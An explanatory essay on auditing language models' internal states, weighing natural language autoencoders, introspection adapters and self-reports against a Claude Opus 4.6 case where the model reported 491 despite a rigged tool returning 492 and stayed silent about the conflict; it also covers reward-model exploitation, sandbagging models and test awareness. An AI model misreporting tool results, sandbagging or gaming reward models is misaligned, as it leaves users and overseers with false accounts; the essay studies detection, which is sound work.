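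The descriptions can still be useful in an investigation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the same tendency to please reward models as the Llama model that reported 16 of its 52 behaviours. Even without access to the model's training data, AI agents could discover that it was exploiting known biases in reward models by talking to it and reading its activations through an autoencoder. The introspection adapter never reported this central aim, though the tests used different models and methods. The autoencoder didn't help the agents find many more of the individual behaviours.

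This success is hard to interpret because the verbalizer began as a copy of the suspect model. Its parameters already contained what that model had learned about reward models, so some of the revealing phrases could have come from those parameters rather than from the activation. An auditor may not mind, since the information came from the suspect model either way. The choice of layer also affected the results, as an autoencoder trained on a later layer produced descriptions of particular habits but not of the reward models behind them.

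### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object to using reconstruction as a test of explanations at all. A description might combine the claim that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" with the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim identifies the activation, and the second describes what it does. If the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the first claim alone, the second could be missing or false without affecting the score. Replacing the second with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording shifted the reconstruction.

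They make the same point with the Dallas example. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first gives any idea of how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. In an idealised case where the reconstructor recovers only Texas, the two phrases would get the same score.

In the editing experiments, changing "rewarded" to "penalised" altered the reconstruction enough to change the model's answers, which might suggest that the claims about roles matter. Šekrst and Geld answer that the new word made the reconstructor produce a different activation, and that steering, not the score, showed what this activation does. That seems right, but it also means that the method already includes most of what a proper test needs. They suggest editing only the claim about the role. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support that claim. If it does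 change, researchers can steer the model with the difference and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and then testing these by other means, since they don't treat a good reconstruction as proof. They did this by searching the training data for the cause of the Russian replies and by drawing an attribution graph when a model ignored a tool's result. Šekrst and Geld find this approach sensible but worry that other means are least available for the behaviours people most want to detect, such as hidden aims.

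Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' main example is a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. They generated descriptions of the model's internal state at 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if any description mentioned an evaluation. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and in seven of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion in its text. Only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. Steering the model towards a representation of being tested raised the share of transcripts counted as aware, and rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it the same.

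This is good evidence that something in the activations distinguishes tests from ordinary use. But a representation of exam-like wording, or of artificial prompts in general, would respond in much the same way. Comparing a real student's pasted exam question with a natural-sounding request that the model has good reason to think is a test could separate these possibilities. The word "awareness" is easier to defend if the descriptions mention testing for the second prompt but not the first, because they would then be following the prompt's purpose rather than detecting its style.

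Šekrst and Geld would also like descriptions to separate claims that identify an activation from claims about what it does, and to mark the latter as hypotheses until someone tests them by intervention. They want the error rate for checkable claims reported alongside the score, as the minimum error rate to expect for claims that nobody can check.

### When does consistency make a description truer?

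Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models for self-consistency directly. Ordinary training judges each answer by itself, so it can miss faults that appear only when someone compares several answers, such as a model that changes its view to suit each user. They propose adding a function φ that compares related answers and gives 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they aren't. Training would then maximise

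usual objective + λ × average of φ,

where λ sets how much consistency counts.

The same formula covers self-description if one of the answers describes the others. A model might say that it would refuse one request but accept another, and φ would compare this statement with what the model does. Training can then change either the description or the behaviour so that they match. Pres and colleagues favour changing the description for introspection, and changing the behaviour to help models live up to the standards they state.

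Training can make a model's self-report match its behaviour by changing the report, the behaviour, or both. The difference matters greatly when judging the report. Suppose a model says that it follows misleading hints 10% of the time but actually follows them 60% of the time. Training could raise the stated figure to 60%, lower the real one to 10%, or bring both to 35%. Users would probably prefer the model that follows fewer hints, but only the first change corrects the model's account of how it had been behaving.

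Consistency training makes a description more accurate when something outside the description stays fixed. The explainers trained to predict patching results could not change the target model or the experiments' outcomes, so they could reduce their loss only by predicting better. Accuracy is less assured with the natural language autoencoder because, although the activation stays fixed, training changes both the verbalizer and the reconstructor, and the two can come to use words in nonstandard ways.

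Comparing a model's answers only with each other has a similar weakness. A model can be consistent while giving the same wrong date however the question is phrased. It can also avoid contradicting itself by saying nothing useful, which is why Pres and colleagues want developers to keep the usual objective as well. They also cite work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made some deliberately flawed models more sycophantic. They point out that φ needs an outside source of correct answers in one of their own examples, where a model estimates how often it will be right.

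Even when the model's behaviour is fixed, the choice of training cases matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the 1 is consistent with every sum it gets right, so training its explanations to agree with its correct answers would not change the claim. The training would have to include a case where carrying and the estimate-and-lookup method give different results, such as 36 + 59 with the features for the 6 suppressed.

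## Weighing conflicting explanations of one incident

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model in February 2026, describes a suspected case of deception that also involved arithmetic. Automated tests had found that when a tool returned a wrong or surprising result, the model sometimes told the user that the tool had returned the expected one. In one test, the user asked the model to run code to solve a simple arithmetic problem whose answer is 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

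The user got the right answer but a false impression of what the tool had returned, which could matter a good deal if the tool were, say, a blood test. The user also had no way to check. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who examined the same case, the system prompt said that tool outputs were hidden from the user for security reasons, but also told the model to report results accurately. When the researchers first looked inside the model, they found active features related to bugs and deception, which gave them reason to suspect a lie.

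### Three accounts and what they predict

There are at least three ways to explain the reply:

- **It deceived the user.** The model read 492, and something like an aim to mislead the user about the tool helped to produce 491.
- **It preferred its own earlier answer.** The model had already worked out 491 while reading the question. Both numbers influenced the reply, and the earlier one had more influence.
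- **It failed to read the result.** The 492 had no influence, so the model gave the only number it had.

The tool never supplied 491, so under each of these explanations the model must have got it from somewhere else. Finding an earlier representation of 491 inside the model therefore does little to help us choose between them. The explanations disagree about whether 492 affected the reply, and whether anything related to misleading the user was active in the model before it chose its answer.

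To make the second account more precise, suppose, with invented numbers, that the earlier answer adds 3 to the network's score for 491 and the tool result adds 2 to its score for 492. If the two scores are otherwise equal, 491 is e^(3−2) ≈ 2.7 times as likely as 492, and the model reports it about 73% of the time. Halving the earlier answer's contribution, from 3 to 1.5, should then make 492 the more common reply. If the model never read the result, reducing that contribution should produce other guesses without favouring 492.

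It also helps to know how often models override their tools. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, audited more than 32,000 cases in which models used code to solve mathematics problems. Among the wrong answers, 40 to 60% involved a conflict between the model's reasoning and the tool, and in over half of these conflicts the model trusted its own reasoning. On factual questions, however, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, found that when a tool contradicted an answer that a small instruction-tuned model had got right without it, the model kept its answer only 6.5 to 17.1% of the time. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) reports that models may favour either source, depending on the conditions. The second account is therefore an ordinary explanation when the task is arithmetic, but these frequencies can't establish what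 happened in a single reply.

### The evidence from inside the model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder to describe the model's activations in words. The descriptions suggested that the model had calculated 491 in advance and was returning to that stored answer. They also mentioned deception and awareness of an error, but only at the misreported answer, not at the tokens before it.

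A model computes its activation at a token only after the program has picked that token, so anything that first appears at "491" came too late to cause that choice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model was registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive.

The system card similarly reports that features for deception and mistakes became active after the model had given its answer. On the next token, a model trained to describe activations wrote that the assistant was "about to complete a deceptive response". It also described the answer, 491, as "subtly wrong". That number misreported the tool's output, but it was the correct answer to the problem.

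The researchers then had Claude write the user's next message, and it produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" This is suggestive, since the user in the scenario couldn't see the tool's output and had no obvious reason for doubt. But people also ask "are you sure?" about correct answers. The system card doesn't report how often Claude writes such a message when the tool really has returned 491, which would be a useful comparison.

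The features, the descriptions and the imagined user all draw on what the same network represented after the same reply. A single misleading representation could affect all three, so they are not separate confirmations.

The attribution graph is more informative about the choice itself. A feature for numbers ending in 92, active at the tool result, pushed the model towards 492. A feature for numbers ending in 91, active since the question, pushed it towards 491. The model attended to both when it produced the answer, but more strongly to the earlier one. This is good evidence against the third account, because the tool result did influence the final step.

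Šekrst and Geld say that the graph confirmed the stored-answer explanation. In the Dallas example, however, they treat a graph as a hypothesis until someone changes the model and observes the result. By that standard, "confirmed" is too strong here. The graph estimates how strongly each feature affected the answer, and neither publication describes an experiment suppressing the stored 491.

### Is deception refuted or only unsupported?

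The second account best explains why the model wrote 491. It accounts for the influence of both numbers without assuming a motive that nobody detected before the answer. The evidence neither supports nor refutes deception as an explanation of that choice.

One reason is that the descriptions can miss things. In another test of Claude Opus 4.6, a simulated blackmail scenario, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that even the descriptions of tokens next to these statements didn't mention the suspicion. If the method can miss a thought the model has just written down, the lack of any mention of deception in the descriptions before "491" is weak evidence that there was no deception.

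Nobody has a reliable figure for how often a natural language autoencoder would catch a real deception. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) came closest in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken, kept the cases in which it silently invented a result, and checked whether the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model knew the result was invented. The scores varied so much between training runs of the autoencoder that they decided not to use this test to compare versions.

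Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the usual training makes the descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. The descriptions also rarely state causes. When Karvonen and colleagues looked at prompt changes that altered a model's behaviour, the descriptions explicitly linked cause and effect in only 0.6% of cases. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions reveal that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer, and found that their improved autoencoders did no better than the original design. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

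The graph shows that the model attended more to its earlier answer, but neither publication explains why. The model could in principle have done so because it aimed to mislead. There is no positive evidence for this, and a simpler explanation is that the model preferred a correct calculation to a faulty tool. But the graph as described would look much the same either way.

The most serious gap in the graph's explanation is that it covers only why the model wrote 491, while the suspicion of deception is mostly about the model not saying that the tool returned 492. The signs of deception appeared after the model had written 491, when it could still have disclosed the tool's result. Anthropic concludes that the model recognised the discrepancy afterwards and interpreted its own behaviour as misleading. If a person misspeaks, notices and says nothing, many people would call the silence deceptive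 even though the person hadn't planned to lie. The evidence about why the model chose 491 doesn't settle whether its silence had a similar cause.

### Which intervention would decide it?

The three accounts predict different results for the following changes, none of which either publication reports trying on this case.

| Change | It deceived the user | It preferred its earlier answer | It failed to read the result |
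|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress the stored 491 | No clear prediction | 492 | Other guesses, with no preference for 492 |
| Suppress deception-related features before the answer | 492, or a mention of the conflict | Still 491 | Still 491 |
| Tell the model that the user can see the tool's output | Fewer false reports | Little change | No change |

Suppressing the stored answer would test the second account against the third. The test in the second row would show whether deception helped to cause the answer, but only if the researchers could show that they had suppressed the right features. Otherwise, if the model still answered 491, they might have picked the wrong ones. They would first need to show that the same suppression makes the model more honest in a case where it certainly misleads someone, such as when the system prompt orders it to misstate a tool's result. They would also need to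 suppress random directions of the same size, since any large disturbance might change the answer when the model is almost equally likely to give either of two numbers.

The third change is easy to make because it only involves editing the prompt, but its result is harder to interpret. Mentioning the tool's output again could make 492 more likely by drawing more attention to it, without any change in motive. Other lines of the prompt may also affect the answer. In one case that Karvonen and colleagues investigated, a model invented a file name for a tool call because the system prompt required "NO other text". Without that rule, the model reported that the file was missing.

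A separate experiment could test why the model doesn't mention the conflict. Researchers would write the reply up to "491", suppress the deception-related features from that point on, and measure the probability that the model goes on to mention 492. Suppressing the features should make a correction more likely if they help the model conceal the conflict, and less likely if they help it detect the conflict. Probabilities are better evidence here than a count of corrections, because the model corrects itself so rarely that a count could hardly show a decrease.

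### What a self-report is worth

One could also ask the model whether it had deceived the user. The answer is useful only if models that have deceived someone say so more often than models that haven't. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = P(report | behaviour present) / P(report | behaviour absent).

Multiplying the odds before the report by this ratio gives the odds after it. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9.

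Nobody has published these rates for the tool case, but Shenoy and colleagues published them for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. They applied an introspection adapter, which gets a model to describe its own habits, to two models that a team had trained to sandbag in an exercise for the UK AI Security Institute. Ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify such models reliably. With the adapter, the sandbagging models reported something like sandbagging in 33.0% of their responses, compared with 15.8% for similar models with other hidden faults.

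The likelihood ratio for a positive report is 33.0 / 15.8, or about 2.1. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a new model sandbags. One positive report raises the odds from 0.111 to 0.232, which is a probability of about 19%. For a negative report, the ratio is 67.0 / 84.2, or about 0.80, and the probability falls from 10% to about 8%.

If, for example, 100 of 1,000 models sandbag and each model gives one response, about 33 of those 100 will report sandbagging, but so will about 142 of the other 900. Most of the positive reports are therefore false, even though a sandbagging model is about twice as likely to give one.

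Even the ratio of 2.1 is uncertain. Shenoy and colleagues counted any claim of deliberate underperformance, including claims with the wrong details. A typical response said the model would get questions about current events wrong unless the user gave a password, which resembles the habits the adapter was trained to report. The sandbagging models might also share some unrelated property with the models the adapter was trained on. Finally, the researchers had no harmless models of the same kind for comparison. If the true false-alarm rate were 25%, the ratio would be only 1.3.

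### Why ten answers are not ten witnesses

Repeating a weak test can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Multiplying the ratios for three positive reports in a row gives 2.1 × 2.1 × 2.1, or about 9, which would raise a 10% probability to 50%. The same method would give a probability of about 99.9% if 33 of 100 responses were positive.

Multiplying is correct only if, once we know whether the model sandbags, one answer tells us nothing more about the next. Answers from one model don't meet this condition because they come from the same parameters and the same adapter. A harmless model that for some reason likes to talk about passwords will probably do so again when someone repeats the question. For two positive reports, the correct ratio is

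[P(first | S) / P(first | not S)] × [P(second | first, S) / P(second | first, not S)],

where S means that the model sandbags.

In the extreme case, each model gives the same answer every time, and 33.0% of sandbagging models and 15.8% of the others always say yes. After the first yes, a second is certain for both kinds of model, so the second bracket equals 1 and a thousand yeses would be no stronger evidence of sandbagging than one. Real models fall somewhere between this extreme and fully independent answers, and two sandbagging models are too few to show where.

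Repeated questioning still helps an auditor measure how often a particular model reports sandbagging. The auditor can then compare that rate with the rates of many models known to sandbag and many known not to. A rate of 33% is suspicious if hardly any of the models known not to sandbag reach it, but not very suspicious if one in five does, however many thousands of answers the rate is based on.

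### A strong yes and a feeble no

Some tests rarely give false alarms but miss most cases. In concept injection tests, Claude has detected and named an injected concept on about a fifth of trials, with no false alarms in 100. The second row of the table assumes a similar test, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Both rows start from a probability of 10%.

| Test | Yes when present | Yes when absent | Probability after a yes | Probability after a no |
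|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, sandbagging | 33.0% | 15.8% | 19% | 8% |
| Few false alarms, many misses | 20% | 1% | 69% | 8% |

A yes from the second test is almost ten times as strong evidence as a yes from the adapter, because the second test hardly ever returns a yes when the state is absent. A no from either carries about the same weight. The second test returns a no 80% of the time when the state is present and 99% of the time when it is absent, so a no is the likely result either way.

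The value of a yes also depends heavily on the exact false-alarm rate. Even with no false alarms in 100 trials, the true rate could be 3%, in which case a yes would raise the probability to 43% rather than 69%.

### The written verdict

An investigator who has weighed all this should write it down so that someone else can disagree with a particular part. For the tool case, the verdict might look like this:

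| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 491 because an answer it had computed while reading the question outweighed the tool's 492 |
| Rivals | It wrote 491 in order to mislead the user; it never read the tool's result |
| Test | An attribution graph for the answer, and descriptions of the activations before and after it |
| Control | None reported, such as a matching run in which the tool returned 491 |
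| Result | Both numbers influenced the answer, the earlier one more strongly; signs of deception appeared only once the model had written 491 |
| Not tested | Suppressing either number or the deception-related features; why the model didn't mention the conflict |

The claim should be no broader than the test. "The model wasn't being deceptive" is too broad because it would also cover the model's silence, which the graph doesn't explain. The rival explanations need to be included alongside the claim because a result that fits the claim may fit them equally well, as the stored 491 does.

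It's best to decide what counts as a positive result before running the test. Karvonen and colleagues provide a good example. They sampled 30 responses to each version of a prompt and counted a proposed cause as real only if changing it altered the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the frequency changed by 15 points or less. They also excluded experiments that changed several things at once.

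If a verdict relies on a self-report, the result should include both error rates and the models used to measure them. For a new model that reported sandbagging once with the adapter attached, the entry could read: "One positive report raises the estimated probability of sandbagging from 10% to about 19%. The error rates come from two sandbagging models and a set of models with other faults. No harmless models were tested."
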